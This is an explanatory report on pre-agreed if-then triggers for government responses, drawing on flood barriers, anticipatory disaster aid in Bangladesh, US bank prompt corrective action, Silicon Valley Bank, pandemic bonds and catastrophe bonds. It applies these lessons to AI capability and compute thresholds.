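# Pre-agreed if-then triggers for automatic responses by governments and treaty bodies

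## What a pre-agreed trigger is and why governments use one

A pre-agreed trigger is a rule that ties a response to a condition before the condition arises, so that nobody has to make a new decision during an emergency. Governments have put triggers into alliances, sanctions, budgets and bank regulation, and researchers now propose them for artificial intelligence (AI).

A simple trigger closes the Maeslant Barrier, a pair of gates across the waterway between Rotterdam's port and the North Sea, to protect the land around the city. According to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page from Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs it, the gates close automatically when forecasts put the water more than 3 metres above average sea level near Rotterdam or more than 2.9 metres near Dordrecht. Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman, in *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*, date the first automatic closure to the storm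 of 21 December 2023, 26 years after the barrier entered service. Every earlier closure was either a test or the result of an operator intervening.

The barrier has every part a trigger needs. The *condition* is the danger itself, in this case a storm surge high enough to flood the province of Zuid-Holland. Officials can rarely observe a danger directly and in time, so they pick an *indicator*, a quantity or event that represents it. At Rotterdam the indicator is the forecast water level, and the *threshold*, the value at which the response is due, is 3 metres. A *determining body* declares that the indicator has passed the threshold. This is a computer at the barrier, but in most public affairs it is a minister, a council or a regulator. The *response* is to fill two gates, each 210 metres wide, with water so that they sink to the bottom within two hours.

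The remaining part is a way to stop or revise the rule. Rijkswaterstaat keeps a team ready to intervene manually if the automatic process goes wrong. Revising the rule takes longer, and it matters more the longer a trigger goes unused. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises lawmakers to provide for changing the threshold and for replacing the indicator if it stops tracking what the law is meant to address. No indicator tracks perfectly. If the forecast is too high, the gates block shipping unnecessarily (a false trigger), and if it is too low, they stay open during a flood (a missed trigger).

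### Degrees of automaticity

Automaticity means how little further decision stands between the declaration and the response. Four degrees cover most real cases:

- **The response executes itself.** The Maeslant gates sink once the forecast passes 3 metres.
- **The response takes effect unless someone stops it.** Under the "snapback" procedure for Iran, United Nations sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.
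- **The response follows an official finding.** A Dutch water board closes the road openings in its sea dyke whenever the official forecast reaches 3 metres.
- **There is only a duty to consult.** Article 4 of the NATO treaty obliges the allies to talk when one of them considers its security under threat.

These categories overlap somewhat. People can also interrupt the Maeslant Barrier, but that power exists to guard against malfunction, whereas the Security Council's vote was a political choice. NATO's Article 5, the promise of mutual defence, falls between a finding and a consultation because each ally chooses its own contribution.

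### Saving time

The water board in the list is Noorderzijlvest, in the north of the country, which closed the passages through its dyke during the same storm that closed the Maeslant Barrier. According to its notice that day, *Closure of dyke passages at 14:00 due to high water*, forecasters expected the water at Delfzijl to reach 3 metres at about 5 p.m. and 3.5 metres at about 7 p.m. The board's protocol requires closure three hours before the water reaches 3 metres, so staff began at 2 p.m., diverted the traffic and shut the harbour off. Closing a harbour costs people money, and they might otherwise have argued at length about whether 3 metres was dangerous, but the protocol let the board settle that question in advance, when nobody was in a hurry.

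A trigger saves only the time spent deciding, and someone must still have the means to respond. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that, for AI emergencies, a state needs to know well before a threshold is reached who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise. They rated 13 of the 65 government capabilities they had listed, such as containing a model already in use, against a library of crisis scenarios. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that a government could not use the capability in time without preparing it first. They made the ratings themselves, with at most two per capability, and treat them as tentative.

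### Making a threat or promise believable

A subtler reason for governments to bind themselves comes from economics. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government that always does what is best at the moment can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule. The plan that is best in advance stops being best when it is time to carry it out, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

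Their example is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built there, but once houses exist, it makes sense to protect them with dams and levees. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a house on the plain is worth 10 more to its owner than a house elsewhere, a levee costs the public 20, and a flood without a levee does 30 of damage. Once the house exists, the government builds the levee because 20 is less than 30. The owner foresees this and builds on the plain, gaining 10 while the public pays 20, so society is 10 worse off. If the government could make itself unable to build the levee, the owner would weigh a gain of 10 against a loss of 30 and build elsewhere, and nobody would lose anything. Merely announcing that there will be no levee doesn't deter the owner, because everyone can work out that the government will build one once the houses are there.

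The mathematics is short. In a two-period version the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and a function S measures how well society does. People look ahead, so their first decision depends on both policies: x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂). Their second is x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A government that waits until the second period takes x₁ as a fact and chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

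The best plan, seen from the start, satisfies a longer equation:

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0.

The added term is the effect of the later policy on the earlier decision, here the houses that people don't build because they expect no levee. It is zero only if people ignore the future policy or if their reaction makes no difference to society. A binding trigger brings this effect back into the government's choice of policy.

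This problem arises even when a government weighs the whole future correctly at every step, as it does in Kydland and Prescott's model, because the government cannot make its later self take into account the effect that expectations have already had. The problem can also arise without a conflict of interest. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that it appears even in a society of identical households.

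The more common problem that triggers address is a government that promised to act but no longer wants to when the time comes. *Rules vs. Discretion* (Buol and Vaughan, 2003) gives the example of bank supervisors who announce that they will close any bank whose capital (the owners' own stake) falls below 5 percent of its assets. When a bank does fall below 5 percent, closing it is expensive, so the supervisors let it stay open. Bankers learn from this and keep less capital, more banks get into trouble, and the eventual closures cost more. A trigger that forces the supervisors to act gives bankers a reason to stay well above the threshold. The United States adopted thresholds of this kind in a 1991 banking law, which requires explicit supervisory responses when a bank falls below them and otherwise leaves supervisors discretion.

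Buol and Vaughan think discretion is sometimes better than rules. It lets officials deal with a situation nobody foresaw, and it does little harm if the officials are independent of politics or have a reputation for keeping their word. An official with such a reputation could even break a no-relief promise after a once-in-a-millennium flood without setting off a building boom. So the case for a trigger is strongest where the future is fairly predictable and the promise is hard to believe. AI meets the second condition much better than the first. A government that has promised to hold back a dangerous model will face all the commercial and strategic disadvantages of doing so on the day the promise falls due, but it will know little in advance about what the model can do.

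A promise between rival states may need more than a written rule to be believed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince others that it would not use advanced AI for a first strike. It could place valuable resources with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise, or build machinery that destroys or locks key American assets if it detects such a strike. The paper treats these ideas as speculative and far outside what national security officials would now accept, which seems right. They still show how much a state might have to give up to be believed when no court has authority over it.

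### Agreeing before anyone knows who will pay

Buol and Vaughan also describe a flood rule that would pay each victim at most 10 percent of the property's pre-flood value, wherever the property is. Towns on different rivers could plausibly accept this formula in a dry year. It becomes much harder to negotiate after a flood, when one town wants money that the others would have to pay. Agreeing early helps only if the parties don't know who will benefit. A town that floods every decade already knows it will receive payments, and the company with the most advanced AI model can guess that a capability rule would apply to its product first.

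Disagreement about the future can help in a similar way. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, recommends *if-then commitments*, under which stated safeguards must be in place if an AI model has a stated capability, with a delay if they are not. People who think the capability is close expect protection soon, while people who think it will never arrive expect to do little beyond some testing, so both can sign. But the parties may later disagree about where the threshold lies or whether anyone has crossed it, which can block action just as effectively. Mengesha and colleagues illustrate this problem with climate negotiations.

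### Rules and standards

How precisely to write the condition is an old question in law. "Close any bank with capital below 5 percent" is a rule, while "close any bank in an unsafe condition" is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is set. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards. Rules therefore tend to take more work to create, since somebody has to decide beforehand whether the number should be 5 or 8. Standards take more work to use, both for the banker who must guess what "unsafe" means and for the official who must decide. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily look up what it requires. But a precise rule may catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones.

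There are two reasons to write a trigger as a precise rule rather than a vague standard, even if officials will use it only once in 26 years. First, officials would have to interpret a vague trigger in the middle of a crisis, when they have the least time. Second, people consult a threshold long before it is reached, as bankers do when they check a balance sheet against the 5 percent line. A rarely used trigger might otherwise be better written as a standard, because a rule takes work to draft at the start, while a standard takes work each time it is applied.

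### The AI vocabulary

Most AI triggers concern *frontier models*, which Bommasani and colleagues define as the most capable foundation models. Foundation models are general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can serve many applications. The models that count as frontier change as more capable ones appear. Bommasani and colleagues' examples from March 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both of which newer models have long overtaken.

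A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, for instance whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A *capability threshold* is the level of capability at which an if-then commitment applies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes an example from April 2026, when OpenAI's tests put its model GPT-5.5 in the company's "High" risk class and the company responded by introducing deployment safeguards and a restricted access programme.

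*Training compute* is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known legal thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (ten trillion trillion). In the United States, Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, set reporting thresholds at 10²⁶. These numerical thresholds are rules in Kaplow's sense, while "systemic risk" is much closer to a standard.

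*AI-automated AI research* means AI systems doing the work of the researchers who build AI, which could speed up every later advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one threshold for it from the developer Anthropic: the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic defined a higher threshold, for a dramatic acceleration in progress, quite precisely in numbers but did not indicate how it would measure them, so part of the work of writing the rule remained unfinished. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised the possibility in its review of an Anthropic risk report that AI might accelerate research substantially before it fully automates the work. A trigger set at full automation would then fire late.

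### Why AI has revived the idea

Governments use pre-agreed triggers mainly for speed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. A large improvement can arrive while a bill responding to earlier results is still in committee. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of ten attempts at a long simulated cyberattack, while the company's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, completed six.

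Waiting for better evidence may therefore leave society exposed, but acting early may entrench measures that do not work. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. A trigger partly resolves it, because a government can decide on the response now and leave the date open. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with the usual practice of ranking risks by likelihood and preparing for the worst of them. Britain's national security risk assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks beyond a two-year horizon. Experts' forecasts for AI differ by orders of magnitude, but an evaluation used as a tripwire does not require a forecast of when a model will reach the threshold.

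Governments also have a political reason to settle the response early. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction have become too serious to ignore. If so, unless governments have drafted something beforehand, they will do much of their bargaining during the crisis, which is the worst time for it. They will also need to see the crisis coming. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges them to restrain development before systems can automate AI research, and to require developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware. Without such reports, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

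## Judging how much time a trigger would save

A trigger mainly saves the time spent deciding, so it speeds up a response only if deciding is what makes the response slow. After a threat appears, a government has to go through four stages before its response takes effect. *Detecting* means noticing that the indicator has moved. *Declaring* means officially confirming that it has passed the threshold. *Deciding* means choosing a response, finding the money and getting approvals. *Carrying out* means doing all the work that staff then have to do.

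A trigger does not speed up detection, and it speeds up carrying out the response only if money, staff and legal powers are ready beforehand. The official declaration may even take longer, if people who would have argued about the response argue about the threshold instead.

Suppose an AI model already on the market turns out to be so good at breaking into computer networks that the government wants the company to restrict access. The numbers of days in this table are assumptions.

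| Stage | No trigger | Trigger only | Trigger, with money, staff and powers ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Declaring | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Deciding | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| Carrying out | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| **Total** | **140** | **82** | **52** |

The trigger alone saves 58 days and preparation saves another 30. How much those days matter depends on when the harm comes. If criminals start using the model on day 60, only the prepared government acts before they do. If nobody notices the capability for 300 days instead of 30, the trigger and preparation still save 88 days, but the response takes 322 days instead of 410. A government that slow to notice would gain more from testing models sooner.

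### Releasing disaster aid on a forecast

The best measurements of what a trigger saves come from disaster aid. Agencies traditionally wait for a flood, find out who needs help and then raise the money. Under *anticipatory action*, they release money when a forecast passes a threshold. The Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026) counts 146 such activations in 54 countries during 2025, worth almost $120 million.

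The largest financier is the United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF). For each country and hazard, the fund and its partners agree beforehand on a framework that sets the forecast threshold, what each agency will do and how much money it will get. CERF (2025) lists 25 frameworks, some still in preparation, in 20 countries. They are meant for shocks that come roughly once every three to five years. The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator approves each framework in advance, typically for two years at first.

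The framework for the 2020 monsoon floods in Bangladesh, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), shows how much preparation a trigger takes. CERF set aside $5.34 million for floods on the Jamuna River. The agencies wrote their proposals and budgets before the season, and CERF had the approval letters ready to send. Bank transfers would have been too slow, so the agencies arranged to advance their own money. A team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent Society checked the forecasts twice a day and would announce a trigger by email and WhatsApp.

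There were two triggers. The readiness trigger funded low-cost preparations, such as checking lists of households, when a ten-day forecast gave a more than 50 percent chance that the river's flow at the Bahadurabad gauge would pass 100,000 cubic metres a second over three days, which happens about once in five years. The activation trigger released the cash when the national five-day forecast put the water 0.85 metres above the government's danger level of 19.5 metres. If no activation followed by the end of October, the agencies would return any unspent money. This let staff start work on an uncertain forecast without committing all the money.

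### July 2020

The UN approved the plan on 26 June. Hassan (2021), in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, reconstructs what followed. The readiness trigger fired at 4 p.m. on Saturday 4 July, a holiday, and CERF released the money within four hours, its fastest allocation ever. The activation trigger fired on 11 July. Forecasters expected the river to cross the threshold on 15 July, but it crossed on 14 July, so the agencies had one day less to act.

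The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, sent cash to 23,434 households on five days between 14 and 30 July, according to *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026). More than half received it on 14 July, and the average household had it seven days before the water peaked locally. In the severe flood of 2019, cash from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) reached households 100 days after the peak.

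The trigger accounts for only part of the difference. Ten days passed between the readiness trigger and the first payment. CERF took four hours of that to release the money, and the rest went on preparing, waiting for the shorter forecast and making the payments. Bangladesh also had lists of poor households, 92.6 million registered mobile wallets and good river forecasts. Without them, CERF would have released the money quickly to agencies that could not pass it on quickly. Even so, WFP paid only 23,434 households, against 55,500 in the plan. It had targeted 40,000 and reached 38,000 by phone. It had time to hire only one mobile money company, bKash, and households without a working bKash account got nothing.

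Hurricane Melissa, in October 2025, shows more clearly what the trigger itself contributes. CERF had frameworks for Haiti and Cuba but none for Jamaica. It activated Cuba's on 24 October, within four minutes of the forecast reaching the thresholds and five days before landfall there. On 23 October, UN analysts watching the storm for Haiti and Cuba had warned that it would be historic for Jamaica, where it made landfall on 28 October. CERF gave Jamaica $4 million, the same as Cuba, but only in response to the damage. The UN had detected the threat to Jamaica in time but had not made a decision in advance. The four minutes cover only the release of money, and tents and water tanks take longer to arrive.

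### What the early money achieved

WFP sent the cash through bKash, so Pople and colleagues could use households without a working bKash account as a comparison group. Ten to twelve weeks after the payments, they surveyed 6,803 households that WFP had selected for the cash and 2,235 comparison households from the same lists. Each payment was 4,500 taka, about $53 or two weeks' worth of food.

Children in the selected households were 5 percent more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before. Life satisfaction was 18.7 percent higher, though the comparison group's average was only 2 out of 10. The selected households had lost slightly less livestock and cropland and were 23 percent more likely to have moved animals to safety before the flood peaked. In a smaller survey five months after the flood, 29 percent of the comparison households recalled an adult going a whole day without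 eating during it. The selected households were 62 percent less likely to report this.

These effects are modest except for the last, which relies on old memories. The households were not randomly assigned, and those with working accounts had slightly more schooling. The bigger limitation for judging a trigger is that the study compares early cash with no cash, so it can't show whether the same money would have done as much good a month later.

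Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Action for Floods*, tested whether paying flooded households sooner helps them. They randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal in 2022 and 300 in Bangladesh in 2024 to receive cash either within days of the flood peak or later, after about six weeks in Nepal and one or two months in Bangladesh. While the others waited, the early group scored 2.4 percent higher on an index of food consumption and showed fewer signs of depression. These differences largely disappeared once the later groups were paid. The later payments helped close the gap, since Bangladeshi villages that were still waiting remained worse fed than those paid early. On this evidence, paying a month sooner gives households roughly a month of less hunger, which is worthwhile but does not change their prospects.

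Saving time is more useful when it lets people do something that will soon be impossible. *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?* (Humphrey and Kurtz, 2026) reviews trials where this seems to have happened. In Mongolia, cash before an extreme winter helped poorer herders avoid large livestock losses. In north-east Nigeria, households that received $400 before severe floods reinforced their shelters and protected their belongings, although they ate no better than households paid afterwards. The response also has to be big enough. In Somalia, researchers compared a single payment of $210 before a drought with three monthly payments of $70, and only the single payment clearly reduced livestock losses.

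One irreversible moment in AI comes when somebody copies or publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. After that, an order to restrict access to the model achieves very little, because the company no longer holds the only copy. A trigger that saves a week before that point is therefore worth more than one that saves months after it.

### Late, missed and needless activations

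A trigger can work as designed and still be too slow. In Christian and colleagues' trial in Nepal, the trigger fired on 8 October 2022, the river peaked the next day, and the first payments went out on 11 October. Three days is fast, but the forecast had given only one day's warning. For Bangladesh in 2024, their paper dates the trigger to 18 June in one passage and 4 July in another. The first payments went out on 4 July, so they took either 16 days or less than a day.

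Nepal also came close to paying out for very little flooding. Forecasts there were unreliable, and *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability?* describes a stop that allowed the UN's country office to pause an activation after checking other information. In 2022 a forecast met the thresholds, but the flooding quickly subsided. Officials used the stop and, Zoë Scott reports, kept the money for a much bigger flood later. The stop adds some decision-making back into the process, which seems a fair trade-off where the forecast is weak.

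In Bangladesh, a flood pushed the river past the activation level on 29 June 2020, three days after the UN approved the plan, and the water stayed there for 39 hours. The trigger did not fire and released no money because Hassan's team required a forecast of at least 72 hours. Hassan tested the two triggers against records since 1987. The readiness trigger would have fired five times, and the water reached the activation level in two of those years. In three other years, the water reached that level without a readiness warning, so the agencies would have lost their preparation time. The Red Cross could not have taken part because it needed those days to draw up its lists.

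Being ready also costs money whether or not the trigger fires. CERF's commitments to these frameworks grew from about $48 million in 2020 to $125 million in 2025, while the fund expected its lowest annual income in a decade. *Getting Ahead of Humanitarian Crises*, a 2026 evaluation of Germany's funding by the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), found that early action is usually cheaper than late aid, but that the saving depends on large activations and on plans that agencies can reuse. The projects it examined only partly met these conditions. GPPi calls the evidence that early action reduces losses "unambiguous". That goes further than Christian and colleagues' trials, which found no lasting gain in income or assets. GPPi's own evidence came from interviews, documents, a survey and visits to three countries.

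### Which threats suit a trigger

A trigger suits a threat if people can foresee its type, can detect it in time to act, and would respond in much the same way to most of its forms. Floods on the Jamuna meet all three conditions because they come in a known season, an upstream gauge shows them approaching, and cash is useful to nearly every poor household in their path. When CERF chooses countries, it applies part of this test by asking whether a workable forecasting model is feasible.

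A trigger usually helps little when harm builds up from many small events. No single event is big enough to cross a threshold, and by the time the total crosses one, much of the damage has happened. There is also no obvious moment when acting would be decisive. In Niger, where drought coincided with insecurity and crop infestations, Humphrey and Kurtz found that early cash improved food security but protected livelihoods no better than later aid. During the 2021 drought in Somalia, many herders knew the forecast but hesitated, because selling animals early would lock in a loss if the rains improved, and moving them meant travelling through dangerous country. A trigger could have brought these herders money sooner, but nobody could have decided in advance how they should use it.

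Other threats are familiar but still show up too late in the chosen indicator. The World Bank's pandemic bonds, for example, paid out in 2020 only after COVID-19 had spread around the world.

AI threats vary in the same way, and Karnofsky doesn't propose if-then commitments for all of them. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon suits a trigger well, because governments can foresee the danger, tests can reveal the ability before release, and the response is nearly always to restrict access and guard the weights. A gradual loss of jobs, or a growing dependence on AI for advice, suits a trigger about as badly as the drought in Niger.

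The time a trigger would save is harder to judge for AI-automated AI research. Governments can foresee it, but at first only the company doing it can observe it, and the right response depends on how fast the research is going and who else is close behind. A government could still set the first step in advance, such as requiring the company to notify it and admit outside testers, and leave the rest to officials. Bangladesh's readiness trigger worked much like this, with staff starting to phone households a week before anyone had to commit the cash.

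## Choosing what the trigger measures

Once a government decides that a threat suits a trigger, it has to choose an indicator. Insurers call the gap between what the indicator shows and the harm that occurs *basis risk*. Even when the rule works exactly as written, a river gauge's reading can stay below the threshold while a village upstream floods, or pass it while everybody stays dry.

### Kinds of indicator

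An indicator can measure an early sign of harm or confirmed harm. A rain forecast comes early but is often wrong, while a count of flooded houses is accurate but comes after the flood. The earlier the sign, the cheaper the response usually has to be, as with the readiness trigger in Bangladesh.

Many indicators are proxies for the danger. Regulators can't directly measure the probability that a bank will fail, so they look at its accounts. A proxy is useful only while it moves with the danger, and that relationship can change. For example, computing power becomes a less reliable proxy for the danger of an AI model when developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it.

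A rule can also trigger a response after a single event or only after a pattern. One high reading may come from a broken gauge or a fluke. Requiring several weeks of growth filters out flukes, but it delays the response by the same amount of time.

Finally, the choice of measure affects who supplies the figure. Anyone with the right equipment can measure the air pressure in a hurricane, but a bank knows more about its own loans than any examiner does, and an AI company knows more about its unreleased models. If a trigger relies on private figures like these, the party that the response would hurt controls the evidence for triggering it. Private figures are often the earliest ones, so a government that insists on evidence outsiders can check may have to act later.

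### Bank capital

The United States has used a trigger based on a stand-in for more than thirty years. Congress created *prompt corrective action* in the 1991 banking law, after regulators responded too slowly to a wave of failures among savings institutions. The trigger measures a bank's capital, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the public fund that insures deposits.

Regulators measure a bank's capital with four ratios. Three divide capital by the bank's assets weighted for risk, so that a safe bond counts for less than a business loan. These three use successively narrower definitions of capital: total capital, "tier 1" and "common equity tier 1", which is mostly ordinary shares and retained profits. The fourth, the leverage ratio, divides tier 1 capital by unweighted assets. The thresholds and main steps below come from *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a manual from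 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage | Step due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | None, but the bank may not pay dividends that would make it undercapitalised |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Limits on some deposits obtained through brokers and on deposit rates |
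| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 6% | Under 4.5% | Under 4% | No dividends, a plan to restore capital within 45 days, limits on growth and new business |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 4% | Under 3% | Under 3% | One or more stronger measures, such as a forced sale of shares, and limits on executives' pay |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | – | – | Closure, normally within 90 days |

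Missing any one ratio puts a bank in a lower category. The bottom category depends instead on tangible equity, a strict measure of capital that leaves out most intangible assets. A bank falls into it when its tangible equity is 2 percent or less of its total assets.

The closure deadline is somewhat flexible. Under the law, as printed in govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, the regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver or conservator to take over the bank, or to document, with the FDIC's agreement, why some other action would be better. A decision to take other action lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes it again. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it became so, the regulator must appoint a receiver, unless the bank is solvent and improving on several measures and the heads of the regulator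 and the FDIC both certify that they don't expect it to fail.

The trigger's first severe test was the financial crisis that began in 2007. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *Bank Regulation* (2011). Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories. Of these, 270 failed, 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, 46 dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and 30 recovered. Another 25 banks failed without setting off the trigger.

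All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for the 25 banks that bypassed the process. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that prompt corrective action reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The main reason is that capital falls late. A loss reduces a bank's capital only after borrowers have missed payments and the bank has recognised that it won't get the money back. At the end of 2007, overdue and other nonperforming loans (including repossessed property) came to 3.18 percent of assets at the banks that would later fail and 1 percent at healthy ones. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. Nearly half of the banks that failed after setting off the trigger had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less, which left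 little time for a plan to restore their capital.

Regulators had often noticed the trouble much earlier. GAO looked at 252 banks that failed between 2008 and September 2010 and found that 82.5 percent had been on a watch list within two years of failing, with a median of 631 days between listing and failure. GAO had already reported in 1991, based on a sample of 72 cases, that capital typically lagged behind a bank's problems.

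These figures leave out one possible benefit. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay above the thresholds, and a bank that survived the crisis for this reason would not appear among the 569. Officials also found the 90-day deadline useful because it gave potential buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which led to higher bids. Capital therefore seems a reasonable indicator for deciding when to close a bank, where it matters that the owners can't easily dispute the figure, but it is a poor one for deciding when to start rescuing the bank.

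### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a large bank in California, failed in 2023 while its capital ratios were still high. It had taken in deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose from 0.25 percent in March 2022 to 4.5 percent that December. At the end of 2022, its parent company still had a common equity tier 1 ratio of 12.1 percent, according to the Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal regulator. A bank needs 6.5 percent to count as well capitalised.

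The ratio left out the losses on the bonds. Accounting rules let a bank value bonds it intends to hold to maturity at roughly what it paid for them. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, puts the unrealised losses on these bonds at about $15.2 billion, against $15.5 billion of equity. Subtracting the losses would have left the bank with $0.3 billion of equity, or about $4 billion if it got the same tax relief the Federal Reserve assumed in its calculations for other bonds. Even the higher figure is about 2 percent of the bank's $209 billion of assets, roughly the level at which the law requires closure.

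On 8 March 2023 the bank's parent company announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and would raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and asked to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. About 94 percent of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March, two days after the announcement, and a 90-day deadline is of little use against a failure that fast.

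A stricter capital ratio would not necessarily have helped. The rules in place before the Federal Reserve relaxed them in 2019 would have required the parent to count losses on the bonds it held for possible sale. That would have lowered its ratio only to 10.4 percent, because those rules also left out the much larger losses on bonds held to maturity.

A measure of liquidity, meaning how easily a bank can raise cash, would have given more warning. The standard test compares a bank's liquid assets with the cash it would need in a bad month. The Federal Reserve later estimated that the parent was below the full requirement of 100 percent at the end of every month from March 2022, and at 82.6 percent by February 2023. But the full test no longer applied to the parent. On a reduced version, due to apply from late 2023, it scored 102.5 percent. The Federal Reserve cautions that the parent might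 have managed its cash differently if the test had applied.

Supervisors also had a more direct indicator. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* says that an internal report in June 2022 listed the parent among the banks with the highest unrealised losses relative to capital. No rule tied that figure to a response. A government choosing an indicator should therefore ask which losses or dangers it leaves out, as well as how early it moves.

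### The pandemic bonds

The trigger for the World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility measured confirmed harm. The bank launched the facility in 2016 because donors had been slow to pay for containing the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Part of the money came from *catastrophe bonds*. Investors in these bonds earn interest, but if a defined disaster occurs, they lose some or all of the money they put in to the people the bond protects. The bonds and similar contracts called swaps provided up to $425 million of cover.

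World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists what had to happen before a coronavirus outbreak released any of this money:

- The running total of cases had to reach 250.
- Deaths in the developing countries that the World Bank serves had to reach 250.
- More than one country had to have at least 20 deaths.
- At least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak.
- Confirmed cases had to make up more than 20 percent of all cases.
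- Cases in those developing countries had to be growing exponentially, as calculated by an independent firm, AIR Worldwide.

The terms for Ebola also required deaths abroad. Contagion Live's *Contagion Connect Podcast Tackles Pandemic Bonds* describes a payout of $45 million for 250 confirmed deaths, provided that at least 20 occurred outside the country where the outbreak began. For the outbreak that started in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* reports 2,169 deaths and no payout, because too few people had died in any other country. Michael Bennett of the World Bank told the journalist Strohecker that the bonds were meant for events that crossed borders.

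Bennett's explanation is correct, but it points to a flaw in the design. By the time 20 people have died in a second country, containment has already failed. The condition might suit a fund for helping many countries cope with a pandemic, but it made the bonds nearly useless for preventing one.

The facility also had a cash window, which a committee could open at a government's request. According to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility Pays Out Additional US$30 Million to Support Ebola* (2019), the committee approved $20 million for Congo in February 2019 and $30 million in August. The $50 million total was slightly more than the $45 million that the bonds would have paid at 250 deaths. In this case discretion worked better than the trigger, although it depended on donors having already funded the window.

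COVID-19 did meet the conditions, but slowly. Cases in poor countries first met the growth condition on 31 March 2020. AIR Worldwide also needed the following week's figures to calculate a week's growth, so its report was dated 16 April. On 27 April, nearly seven weeks after the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic, the committee divided $195.84 million among 64 countries. Each received between $1 million and $15 million, and the last transfers went out by 30 September.

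The World Bank points out that the world's poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, 0.62 percent of the global total, when the conditions were met. By that count, the money came early for them. But countries that can't test many people report few cases, so the figure reflects testing capacity as much as the spread of the virus. The trigger has the same weakness, because a poor country with little testing would take longer to reach the threshold, although it would probably need the money more.

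The payout was the maximum for a coronavirus, and donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums for the cover. The World Bank did not renew the bonds when they matured in July 2020, and it closed the whole facility in April 2021.

### Jamaica's catastrophe bonds

Jamaica has used a much simpler indicator, the air pressure at a storm's centre. Its $150 million catastrophe bond, which the World Bank issued in 2024, covers hurricanes over four seasons. The bond's terms divide the area around the island into boxes on a map. When a storm passes through a box, an independent firm compares its central pressure with the threshold for that box. If it is low enough, Jamaica gets some or all of the money, depending on how low the pressure fell and where.

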